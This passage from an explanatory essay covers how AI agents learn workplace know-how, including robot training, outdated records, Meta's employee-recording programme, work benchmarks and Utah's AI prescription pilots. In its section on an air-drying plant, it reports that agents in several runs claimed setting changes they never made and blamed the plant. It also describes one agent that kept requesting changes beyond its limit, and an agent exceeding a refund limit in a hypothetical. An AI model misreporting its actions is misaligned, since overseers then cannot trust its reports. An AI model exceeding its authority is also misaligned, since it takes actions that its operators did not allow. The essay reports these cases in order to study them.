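Fu and colleagues also tested whether a day's experience helped. After getting feedback on every step they had missed, agents spent a second day on the same types of task with different details. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and the average for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Both did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones.

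The researchers found that the agents drew narrow lessons from their mistakes. An agent that forgot a step on the first day made a note about that step, but on the second day it might fail at a different one, where the note was useless or misleading. A person might conclude from the same mistake that she should reread the whole request before finishing. Most of the changes were small enough to be partly chance, and two days is a short time to learn a job, but keeping notes clearly does not guarantee improvement.

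### Learning by trial

An agent can acquire know-how without being taught, by trying things and keeping what works, and it may arrive at a method that no employee uses. Deep Blue won at chess without seeing the board as a grandmaster does. In an office, an agent could work out who handles each plant's invoices by sending them to people and noting who returns them.

Suppose there are five specialists, the agent tries them in random order and the wrong ones return the invoice the same day. It will make on average

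*(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2*

mistakes for each plant, or 24 for twelve plants. That is a small nuisance, and afterwards the agent has the clerk's list without having asked the clerk.

The agent could find a refund limit the same way. If it knows that a clerk may approve £41 but not £60, the highest amount she may approve, in whole pounds, is one of 19 values. The agent can find it in at most five attempts by always testing the middle of the remaining range. This works well if the software blocks refunds above the limit and tells the agent. If the software lets them through and an auditor finds them a year later, the agent has exceeded its authority several times and has either learned nothing about the limit or wrongly concluded that there isn't one.

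Joo and Kim built the safer arrangement for their air-drying plant. In 14 live runs, an agent had to bring the humidity or temperature into a target range by changing one setting. It was told the goal, but not which setting it could change or by how much. A separate program checked every command against fixed limits and rejected the 25 that broke them, out of 61 it received. The agents learned what they could change partly from these rejections, and reached the target range in 12 of the runs. One agent kept requesting more changes after reaching the limit on total changes, and its run ended after the fifth rejection in a row.

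Eleven of the refused commands concerned the temperature of the chilled water. The plant's own guidance recommends adjusting it together with the setting the agents were allowed to change. The agents were following sensible advice about the equipment, and they could learn only from the refusal that the advice did not apply in this run.

Slow results make trial and error harder. According to Joo and Kim, the temperature of the test chamber responds to a change in the air supply with a time constant of about three hours, which means that it takes three hours to complete 63% of the eventual change. The share that would be visible after ten minutes, when the agent got its next turn, is

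*1 − e^(−10/180) ≈ 0.05*

or about 5%. An agent that took this for the full effect would conclude that the setting hardly mattered, and turn it up much too far.

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents also reported changes they had not made. In one, GLM-5.2 reported five changes while issuing no command for more than three hours. When readings showed that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unsupported statements. An agent that wrote its lessons from an account like GLM-5.2's would record the effects of actions it never took. It should instead learn from the log of commands and sensor readings, which the safety program and the plant's server kept independently.

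Trial and error therefore works well for learning which specialist wants which invoice, but somebody has to tell the agent that every deviation involving medical equipment must go to compliance. Otherwise, the agent could discover that policy only by breaking it, and months might pass before anyone noticed.

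## Bodily skill, changing custom and knowledge that workers withhold

Anyone who knows the policy on medical equipment can explain it to an agent in a sentence. This works only if the policy is still in force and the person is willing to share it. Skills that nobody can put into words can't be taught this way. Better instruments help a great deal with bodily skill but much less with customs that keep changing, and they can make people less willing to show what they know.

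### What hands feel and cameras miss

When a technician pushes a plug into a socket inside a copier, her fingers hide the plug just as the pins meet the holes. She feels whether it is going in straight and hears a click when it is fully in. A video shows her hand moving forward and then stopping, but not whether the plug is going in straight.

Even a clear view would not reveal how hard she pushed. For small movements, the force is roughly

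*F = k × d*

where *k* is the stiffness of the parts and *d* is how far the plug moves after it touches the socket. Suppose that *k* is 10 newtons per millimetre. A camera that locates the plug to within half a millimetre leaves the force uncertain by 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. That could be enough to bend a pin.

A force sensor in a robot's wrist directly measures how hard the robot pushes. Tactile sensors in the fingertips show where the pressure falls and whether the object is slipping, and a microphone can pick up the click. Like an agent that sees only a copier's fault code, a robot that learns from video alone is missing information it needs, and more video will not supply it.

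### What robots have learned from people

Robots do best when the recording contains everything the demonstrator used. *SRT-H* (2025), a study led by Johns Hopkins University, trained a surgical robot on about 17 hours of demonstrations in which people operated it by remote control. The robot was then tested on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, and it clipped and cut the duct and artery of each without human help. People controlling such a robot work mainly from camera images and feel little of what the instruments touch, so the cameras captured most of what guided the demonstrators. However, the gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

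Recording demonstrations by remote control is slow and requires a robot for every demonstrator. In *DexWild* (2025), people instead used their own hands for everyday tasks such as pouring and folding clothes, while wearing small cameras and a device that tracked their fingers. They recorded 9,290 demonstrations in 93 places. A robot trained on these and a smaller set of robot recordings succeeded in 68.5% of attempts in unfamiliar places, nearly four times the rate of one trained only on the robot recordings. An employer could collect such data during ordinary work, but cameras and finger tracking do not measure how hard someone grips.

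*ForceVLA* (2025) added force measurements to a robot that already used cameras and written instructions. Average success across five tasks that depended on contact rose by 23 percentage points, and success reached 80% on tasks such as inserting a plug. This is good evidence that the robot had failed partly because it lacked force information. But a robot that fails to insert a plug one time in five would still be useless on most service calls.

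Practice can make up for some of what demonstrations lack. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a method in which a robot learns from its own attempts and from people who take over when it makes a mistake. The company's robots folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

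By the end of 2025, robots had learned some manual jobs in which a camera can see both the object and the result. They were less reliable at jobs that require judging an object by feel. The field moves fast and these results are a year old, so they are a poor guide to what robots will be unable to do. The results support Collins's view that bodily skill is an engineering problem. Better sensors remove much of the difficulty, although a robot whose fingers are stiffer than a person's may still have to find its own way of doing the job.

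### When a correct record goes out of date

The list of invoice specialists, by contrast, is easy to write down, but it goes out of date because the staff keep changing their assignments. One specialist goes on leave, two others swap plants because one of them gets on better with a supplier, and nobody tells the person who maintains the list.

Suppose there are twelve plants and each changes specialist once every two years on average, so that the chance of a change in any one month is 1 in 24. The chance that one entry is still right after six months is

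*(23/24)⁶ ≈ 0.77*

and after a year it is 60%. The chance that all twelve entries are still right is already down to 60% after one month. The list was correct when the clerk checked it, and nothing in its wording shows which entries have since become wrong.

Priorities can change faster than names do. A finance director who is short of cash may tell the team to pay small suppliers first this month and forget to say when to stop. Norms also change: if a new director likes reminders, the old custom of never sending any becomes a mistake, and staff may work this out from one friendly reply.

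An agent could look for such changes in the log, but they may take months to appear there. If people look up a specialist 40 times a year, spread evenly across the twelve plants, each plant comes up about once every 3.6 months. The agent may therefore learn of a change only after sending an invoice to the wrong person. Recording every conversation would give earlier warning, but somebody would still have to judge whether a remark over lunch had changed the rule or only made an exception to it.

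Old records are especially harmful when they are mixed with new ones. *HoH* (2025) tested this by giving language models outdated passages alongside current ones, using facts that had changed between versions of Wikipedia. The outdated passages made the models' answers considerably less accurate, and sometimes misled them even when the correct information was also provided. The questions were about public facts and the models are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a company today.

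The abandoned project in Gruenbaum and colleagues' fictional company is a more recent example. An employee who had been there would remember that the team had moved on. The agents had only the records, which can look as official for an abandoned project as for an active one.

A company can reduce the damage from outdated rules by recording who last confirmed each rule and when. An agent could then ask about rules that are old or likely to change before relying on them. Always using the newest document is not a safe substitute, because it may be a draft or describe a temporary arrangement. Better instruments can help the agent notice changes sooner, but it will still need continuing contact with people who follow the custom.

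### Meta's recording programme

Whether people will provide that contact depends partly on what they think the company will do with it. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their work computers. Its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites Reuters and CNBC reports that the initiative covered hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack.

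Meta wanted examples of basic computer use. According to a memo seen by Reuters and described in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), the company's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help by just doing their daily work. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a larger aim, a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

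Agents can learn menus and shortcuts by practice, without recordings of staff. But the recordings would also have captured how particular teams handled their problems, which is much harder to learn elsewhere. Meta did not give this as its reason for recording staff, but it would make the data more valuable to the company and give the staff recorded more cause for worry.

Employees asked whether they could opt out, and Bosworth replied that they could not on a work laptop. When they worried that Gmail would be recorded, he suggested avoiding personal email at work. Platformer reports that Meta left out its European staff because of European privacy and labour laws. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews.

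The timing made the programme harder for employees to accept. Meta announced a 10% cut in staff, about 8,000 people, on 23 April, two days after the recording began, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline compiled from reports by the BBC, The Verge and others. TechSpot describes an internal plan, reviewed by Reuters, that would have relied more heavily on agents and cut some teams by as much as 60%. Meta later dropped its plans for a broader round of layoffs. Employees had good reason to connect the recordings with the job cuts, though none of this shows that the recordings influenced who lost their jobs.

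By early June, more than 1,500 of them had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. According to Digit, some could also ask for an exemption, including remote workers with limited internet bandwidth. The organisers still demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever", according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

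Security problems instead led Meta to suspend the programme on 22 June while it investigated. According to Token Runner's timeline, Meta had found on 18 June that more people than intended could see some of the data. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), drawing on Reuters, says the exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, all accessible to the whole company. A mistake in access permissions exposed the data, rather than an outside attack. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed it.

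On 11 September the programme was still suspended, and more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Token Runner had found no later change by 28 October.

Accounts differ on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings. The Next Web's June article describes them as training data for Meta's models. Business Standard says Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained a model on them, and Token Runner found the published accounts contradictory and took no position. The episode therefore provides a lot of evidence about how employees react to such recording, but none about how much an agent can learn from it.

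### Why people keep things to themselves

Fear of losing a job is the most obvious motive for withholding knowledge. The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, according to Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*. HRD's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity* reports that 35% said they were hoarding knowledge because they feared being replaced.

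People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher. Some who did admit it may have meant only that they don't volunteer what they know. Canadian HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with ‘knowledge hiding,’ job insecurity* distinguishes hoarding from hiding, and defines hiding as deliberately refusing to share expertise with colleagues or superiors. An interviewer can probably overcome some hoarding by asking good questions, but someone who is hiding an answer can say she doesn't know. The survey also could not measure how important the missing knowledge was.

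Workers who are ranked against their colleagues have another reason to withhold what they know, even where nobody expects to be dismissed, because the best of them would lose their advantage by sharing it. Suppose a company pays a bonus to the fastest fifth of its clerks, and one of them lets an agent learn her shortcuts, which it then suggests to everyone. She works as fast as before, but her colleagues catch up and she loses the bonus. The chat tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied narrowed the gap between staff in much this way.

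People also hide workarounds that break official rules. The French copier technicians who kept private notes told managers that they followed the manual. A clerk who phones a supplier instead of sending the required form may save everyone a week, but a recording would be evidence that she ignored the procedure. Missing these workarounds affects an agent more than their share of the work would suggest, because people invent them for the cases that the procedure handles badly.

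A person may have all these motives at once, and all of them may be justified. Better instruments do not remove these motives, and a camera can record a clerk's workaround only if she uses it while the camera is on.

### How recording changes the work

Suppose that 10 of every 100 refund requests call for an unofficial workaround, and that clerks pause the recording for eight of those ten. The log then contains 92 cases, of which two show the workaround:

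*2 ÷ 92 ≈ 2%*

An agent trained on the log would put the workaround at about a fifth of its real frequency. The pause button is worth having because it protects people's privacy, but the cases it removes differ from the rest. Meta's pauses were meant for sensitive tasks, so they would have had a similar effect. If the clerks instead left the recorder on and followed the official procedure while someone was watching, the log would be complete but still misleading.

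Measurement can change the work more directly. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who saw patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. She reviewed their histories, adjusted their medicines and often worked through interpreters. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients.

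Duong's case is about performance monitoring, and nobody was training an agent on her appointments. But if a pharmacist in her position complied with the time target, later recordings would contain shorter conversations. An agent trained on them might learn that a few minutes are enough for a patient who needs an interpreter. The recordings would be accurate, but they would show how pharmacists work under the target rather than how a good pharmacist would choose to work.

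People may also change how they write. According to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026), staff are under growing pressure to communicate with each other in ways that let AI harvest the information. This could help, for instance if colleagues write down reasons for decisions that they would otherwise leave unsaid. But people who know that every message is stored may give their frank explanations only in person. A company could then have more messages but learn less from them about why people made their decisions.

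An employer can limit these effects by keeping the recordings away from managers who assess performance, and by promising not to punish workarounds it discovers. Employees will believe such promises only if the company can keep them. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but then left performance data accessible to the whole company.

### Who owns what a worker knows

Employers have a reasonable claim to much of this knowledge. They pay for the time people spend acquiring it, and both they and their customers suffer when the only person who knows how something works falls ill or retires. In Adaptavist's survey, 60% of workers also worried about losing critical knowledge when colleagues leave. Fast Company points out that any company trying to automate its workflows needs to know how people actually perform them.

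Workers can reply that the company has paid them to do the job, not to teach a replacement. Platformer compares Meta's programme with Taylorism, the practice of timing and dividing up skilled factory work so that cheaper workers could do it. RTÉ reports that Henry Ford's supervisors timed workers to a tenth of a second in 1913, but says Meta had a different purpose, which was to train agents to do white-collar work on their own. A clerk is no longer paid after she leaves, but any number of copies of an agent can keep using the methods it learned from her.

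American and English courts have long distinguished an employer's trade secrets from the general skill and knowledge that a worker may take to the next job. Courts usually treat a customer list as a trade secret and the ability to calm an angry customer as general skill. A recording of a worker calming a customer may belong to the company as a document, but it also captures a skill that she inevitably takes with her when she leaves.

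Ownership is also unclear when the sellers are workers. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI, through the company Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real work from previous jobs after removing confidential material. A spreadsheet may show how its author thinks, but her former employer may own it. The Next Web notes a separate limit in European law, which treats employees' consent to data collection as doubtful because people who depend on an employer may not feel free to refuse.

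Whether sharing is worthwhile for the worker depends on what she gets and what she risks. If only money matters, she should share when

*P > r × L*

where *P* is the payment, *r* is how much sharing increases her chance of losing the job, and *L* is what losing it would cost her. If *L* is $40,000 and *r* is 5%, anything above $2,000 is enough. If *r* is 50%, she needs more than $20,000.

People who teach AI for a living typically earn between $20 and $200 an hour, according to a report by the television programme *60 Minutes* that Token Runner cites. Twenty hours' pay at $100 an hour would cover the smaller risk but only a tenth of the larger one. The work can also end abruptly, as it did for at least 500 tutors at Elon Musk's company xAI in September 2025. The economist Daron Acemoglu told *60 Minutes* that few people have such jobs compared with the number AI will replace.

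An employer can also make sharing worthwhile by reducing *r*. It could guarantee contributors' jobs for a fixed period, or put them in charge of checking what the agent has learned, which someone has to do anyway. Adaptavist's Neal Riley, quoted in Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025), wants companies to reward people for sharing and show them how their careers can develop alongside the technology. Xerox's technicians wanted their names on their tips more than money, but there was no plan to replace them with the database.

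A worker's bargaining position depends on how many colleagues know the same thing. A clerk who refuses to explain the refund rules protects nobody if nineteen colleagues can also explain them, so she may as well accept payment for doing it. She has more leverage if only she knows why a certain supplier's invoices always arrive wrong, because the company cannot ask anyone else. People therefore have the most reason to withhold, or charge for, the knowledge that an agent would find hardest to get elsewhere.

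## How to judge whether an agent knows the work

An employer may have recorded its experts, interviewed them and paid them for what they know, and still be unsure whether its agent has learned the job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two of the best-known published benchmarks, are of limited help here. They are built from real professional work, but they necessarily leave out most of the knowledge that is specific to one workplace.

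### Professional work with a complete brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark made at OpenAI that covers 44 occupations. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, the finished product and usually some reference files. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

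For 220 of the tasks, a professional from the same occupation compares unlabeled products from a model and a human and says which is better. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. A single verdict is fairly noisy, since graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as product designs, architectural drawings and computer games. Most were bought from freelancers on Upwork, and the projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared the agent's product with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The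 evaluators could evidently recognise acceptable work more reliably than anyone could specify it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). About 36% of the early products were incomplete and 18% had problems such as corrupt or empty files, failures that had little to do with subtle professional knowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents finishing the work and checking that the files open.

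These projects require a lot of professional knowledge but very little local knowledge. The freelancer who had done each project supplied the brief and the input files, and the researchers asked for anything that was missing, so somebody had already asked the questions a newcomer would need to ask before an agent saw the project. The index also excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The grading leaves out local custom too, because evaluators judge the work as a "reasonable client" would and don't know about any preference of the original client, such as a dislike of green, that the brief doesn't mention.

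GDPval has the same limit, and Patwardhan and colleagues list "extensive tacit knowledge" among the things it does not cover. They did test less complete briefs, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find certain data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. It is now an old model, and newer ones may cope better. But the agent still had the reference files and could have found some of the missing details there, whereas a custom that no file mentions would be harder to discover.

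A high score on either benchmark is therefore good evidence that an agent has the skills that professionals take from one client to the next. Employers still have to test what the agent knows about their own customers, machines and rules.

### How an average hides the exceptions

Suppose that a company tests an agent on its own service calls. The agent is right on 99% of routine calls and 40% of exceptions, and exceptions make up 4% of calls. Its overall score is

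*0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.966*

or 96.6%. Even if it got every exception wrong, it would still score 95%. The table compares it with an agent that is slightly worse at routine calls and much better at exceptions. The costs are invented, at £20 for a mistake on a routine call and £400 for a mistake on an exception.

| | Weak on exceptions | Strong on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on routine calls | 99% | 97% |
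| Right on exceptions | 40% | 90% |
| Right overall | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Routine mistakes per 1,000 calls | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Mistakes on exceptions per 1,000 calls | 24 | 4 |
| Cost of mistakes per 1,000 calls | £9,792 | £2,176 |

The overall scores are almost identical, but one agent's mistakes cost more than four times as much as the other's. A company that reports the two kinds of call separately will see the difference.

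Win rates also count every loss equally, however severe the mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost to a human's. The experts most often judged these products acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent gets fewer than 5% of exceptions wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the agent would get *n* exceptions in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ. The company needs enough cases to bring this below 5%:

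*0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051*

*0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048*

It therefore needs 59 straight successes. If 4% of calls are exceptions, collecting 59 exceptions takes an average of 59 ÷ 0.04 = 1,475 calls, taken as they come, and about 1,800 for a 95% chance of getting that many. Somebody must also check whether each call was an exception, because the log seldom marks them.

A single mistake raises the requirement from 59 exceptions to 93. Good agents will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. An agent that is right on 98% of exceptions has only a 30% chance of getting 59 in a row right (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30). A company that can test more cases should allow for a few mistakes from the start.

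The calculation assumes that all exceptions are of one kind. If the 59 cases include about six examples each of ten kinds, six successes on one kind rule out only an error rate above 39% for that kind. Cases that are too similar are also a problem, because 59 versions of the refilled toner bottle would reveal little about anything else.

The company also needs to know the right answers, and a log of closed calls is not enough, because some faults come back.

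### Tests for what the brief leaves out

A company can avoid checking 1,475 calls by collecting the exceptions in advance, and the people who do the work can best choose them. It could ask each technician for the last few calls that surprised her, or the ones that new colleagues usually get wrong. Joo and Kim did something similar at their air-drying plant when they took test incidents from the operators' journal. But people remember dramatic cases better than dull ones, and a clerk who hides a workaround from her manager won't put it in a test. The company must also keep the cases out of the agent's notes, or it will only find out whether the agent can look up an answer.

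To find out whether the agent uses a particular cue, the company can write pairs of cases that differ only in that cue. It can then give credit only when the agent gets both cases in a pair right. In one pair, two copiers have the same fault code and history, but only one has corrosion on part A. The records don't mention the corrosion, and the agent can discover it only by requesting a photograph or asking the customer to look. An agent that always recommends cleaning part A will be right in half the cases but will never get both cases in a pair right. One that guesses at random will get both right in a quarter of pairs.

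Removing context from a task, as HiL-Bench did, measures how much an agent depends on being told things. The test also needs the complete task for comparison, because an agent that fails the shortened version might have failed the complete one too. If the agent scores as well without the context, it either already knew the missing fact or could infer it, and the company can stop worrying about that fact.

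An agent may also know a rule that no longer applies. Suppose the company lowers its limit for accepting price differences from €250 to €100 and announces this in a message the agent can read. It then gives the agent invoices with differences of €80, €180 and €300. Only the treatment of the €180 invoice should change. An agent that still accepts that invoice is relying on the old rule, and one that now queries the €80 invoice as well has noticed the change but misapplied it. The experiment with outdated Wikipedia facts tested something similar, and Trainee-Bench changed the details of its tasks from one day to the next.

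In all these tests, the company should record whether the agent acted, asked or stopped, as well as whether the result was right. An agent that reaches a correct result without obtaining the facts behind it, as some did in EA-Bench, will fail when those facts are different.

Asking has a cost too, because an agent that asks about everything makes no mistakes and saves nobody any work. The agent should ask when

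*e × M > Q*

where *e* is its chance of being wrong if it goes ahead, *M* is the cost of a mistake and *Q* is the cost of the question. If a question takes a colleague five minutes and a mistake takes two hours to put right, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. For a mistake that takes ten minutes to correct, it should go ahead unless it is more likely wrong than right. A fair test includes some cases where asking is a waste of time.

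### Talking like an expert

A manager might prefer to interview the agent, as she would a job applicant. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. An interview can reveal interactional expertise, but not whether the agent can do the work. A good specialist journalist or the manager of a technical project may acquire a great deal of interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long time, and may never learn to do the work.

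Collins and Evans use imitation games, modelled on Turing's test, to find out whether someone can talk like an expert. A judge who has the expertise sends typed questions to two people, one who also has it and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. In their early experiments, judges found it hard to detect colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally, but usually caught people who pretended to have perfect pitch. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to exposure to the language. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, but few people have grown up among those who talk about recognising notes. When Collins himself posed as a gravitational-wave physicist, seven of the nine physicists who judged the answers could not decide who was the real physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

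Success in an imitation game does not show that Collins could build a detector, or that a colour-blind person could match paint. Language models are strongest in the ability that such a game tests, so a good interview is even weaker evidence about an agent than about a person.

The game could still be useful with a judge from the same office. She could send an agent and a colleague the same questions about which supplier needs watching, what "urgent" means and whom not to remind. If she spots the agent immediately, it lacks local knowledge, and her reasons will help the company identify what is missing. This takes an afternoon, far less time than checking hundreds of calls. If the agent passes, the company still has to watch it work, even though acting on the right answer in an office job can be as simple as sending an invoice to compliance. The agents at the air-drying plant sometimes reported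 changes they had not made.

### Whether good performance is enough

Reliable action across varied cases is all we ask of people when we judge whether they know their work. Nobody inspects a clerk's understanding directly, so her colleagues judge it from what she does, and Ryle thought there was nothing further to find out. The same reasoning is the obvious reply to those who say an agent could pass all these tests by finding a pattern that happens to give the right answers, without grasping why they are right.

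The reply is convincing in principle, but an agent may need to be tested on more cases than a person. We can judge people from a small sample because we know a lot about how human abilities go together. A technician who diagnoses a difficult fault can almost certainly replace a toner bottle. Agents' abilities are less even. A model may interpret an obscure technical note correctly and then fail to ask an obvious question, so its success on hard cases is weaker evidence that it will succeed on easy ones.

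If one of a company's 50 clerks misunderstands something, the mistake affects only her own cases, and a colleague may notice it. Fifty copies of one agent with the same notes will probably share the misunderstanding, so none of them can correct the others. But copying also lets a company test an agent more than any employee would tolerate. The company can run copies through a thousand past cases overnight, then repeat the cases they got wrong with one detail changed.

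### Probation for a program that prescribes

Employers rarely establish whether someone knows the work before hiring them. A manager checks everything a new clerk does at first, then reviews her work after it is done, and eventually checks only a sample. Utah is trying a similar arrangement with AI systems that prescribe medicines. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that the state had approved a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne.

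ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. For each stage, the table's last column gives the highest error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with reviewers finding no errors.

| Stage | Physician review | Upper limit if no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | about 3% |
| 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system issues them | about 0.6% |
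| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | depends on the sample |

These limits apply only to patients like those already seen. Suppose that 4% of the people who use the app have a condition that looks like acne but isn't. The first 100 patients would include about four of them. If the system recognised all four, its error rate on such patients could still be as high as 53%. The 600 patients in the first two stages would include about 24, and recognising all of them would lower the limit to 12%.

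An earlier Utah pilot has the same difficulty with a wider range of medicines. A system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The first 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so they could show that the system handles common renewals well but would provide almost no evidence about a rarely used drug.

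Both pilots reduce this problem by limiting what the system has to know. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments people have approved in advance, and it does not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic's system must pass a case to a physician if it is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. The makers of the breadmaker did much the same when they had users measure the flour. With these limits, the system needs to know less about unusual cases, but it must still recognise them, so reviewers should count the cases it should have passed on but didn't.

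What counts as an error is less clear. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions and all four were mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 9% instead of 3%. But physicians also disagree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed among themselves. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose from 91% to 97% after a second review, which apparently resolved about two thirds of the original disagreements.

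Yesil argues that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and does not prove that patients are safe. The objection is fair, because a physician who reviews the same photograph and form as the system will miss anything those leave out, such as a cream the patient forgot to mention. Comparing some of the prescriptions with what a physician finds when examining the patient in person, or with how the patient is doing two months later, would test the system against information it did not have.

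In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that physicians were still approving every renewal. After about three months it had heard of no serious safety incidents, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that it was too early for firm conclusions about performance. Full review makes the first stage fairly safe for patients, but it does not determine when the evidence is good enough to end that stage. The arithmetic suggests that this should depend on the number of unusual cases the reviewers have seen as well as the number of patients.

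The slides suggest that the state might one day license an AI system much as it licenses a physician, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The comparison is helpful, but a resident learns from her supervisors' corrections, whereas in these pilots people may have to change the system or its rules. The Doctronic pilot has already led to the removal of one drug from the list and clearer procedures for others. A resident could also lose her career if she is careless, while a program has nothing comparable at stake, so somebody else must answer for its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming legal liability for physical harm that its system's outputs cause.

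A person who has passed probation remains the same person, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. The results from the first 600 patients would then come from a system no longer in use. An employer should therefore keep its difficult cases, add new ones as they arise, and test the agent on them again whenever its model, its notes or the local rules change.

Weekly samples are a poor way to catch rare mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, two of them contain the same rare error, and a physician checks 50 at random. The chance that she sees at least one of the two is

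*1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10*

so on average the error would continue for about ten weeks before it reached her desk. She could find it sooner, with no extra work, by spending half her time on cases that are unusual for the system, such as patients whose answers conflict or who come back dissatisfied.
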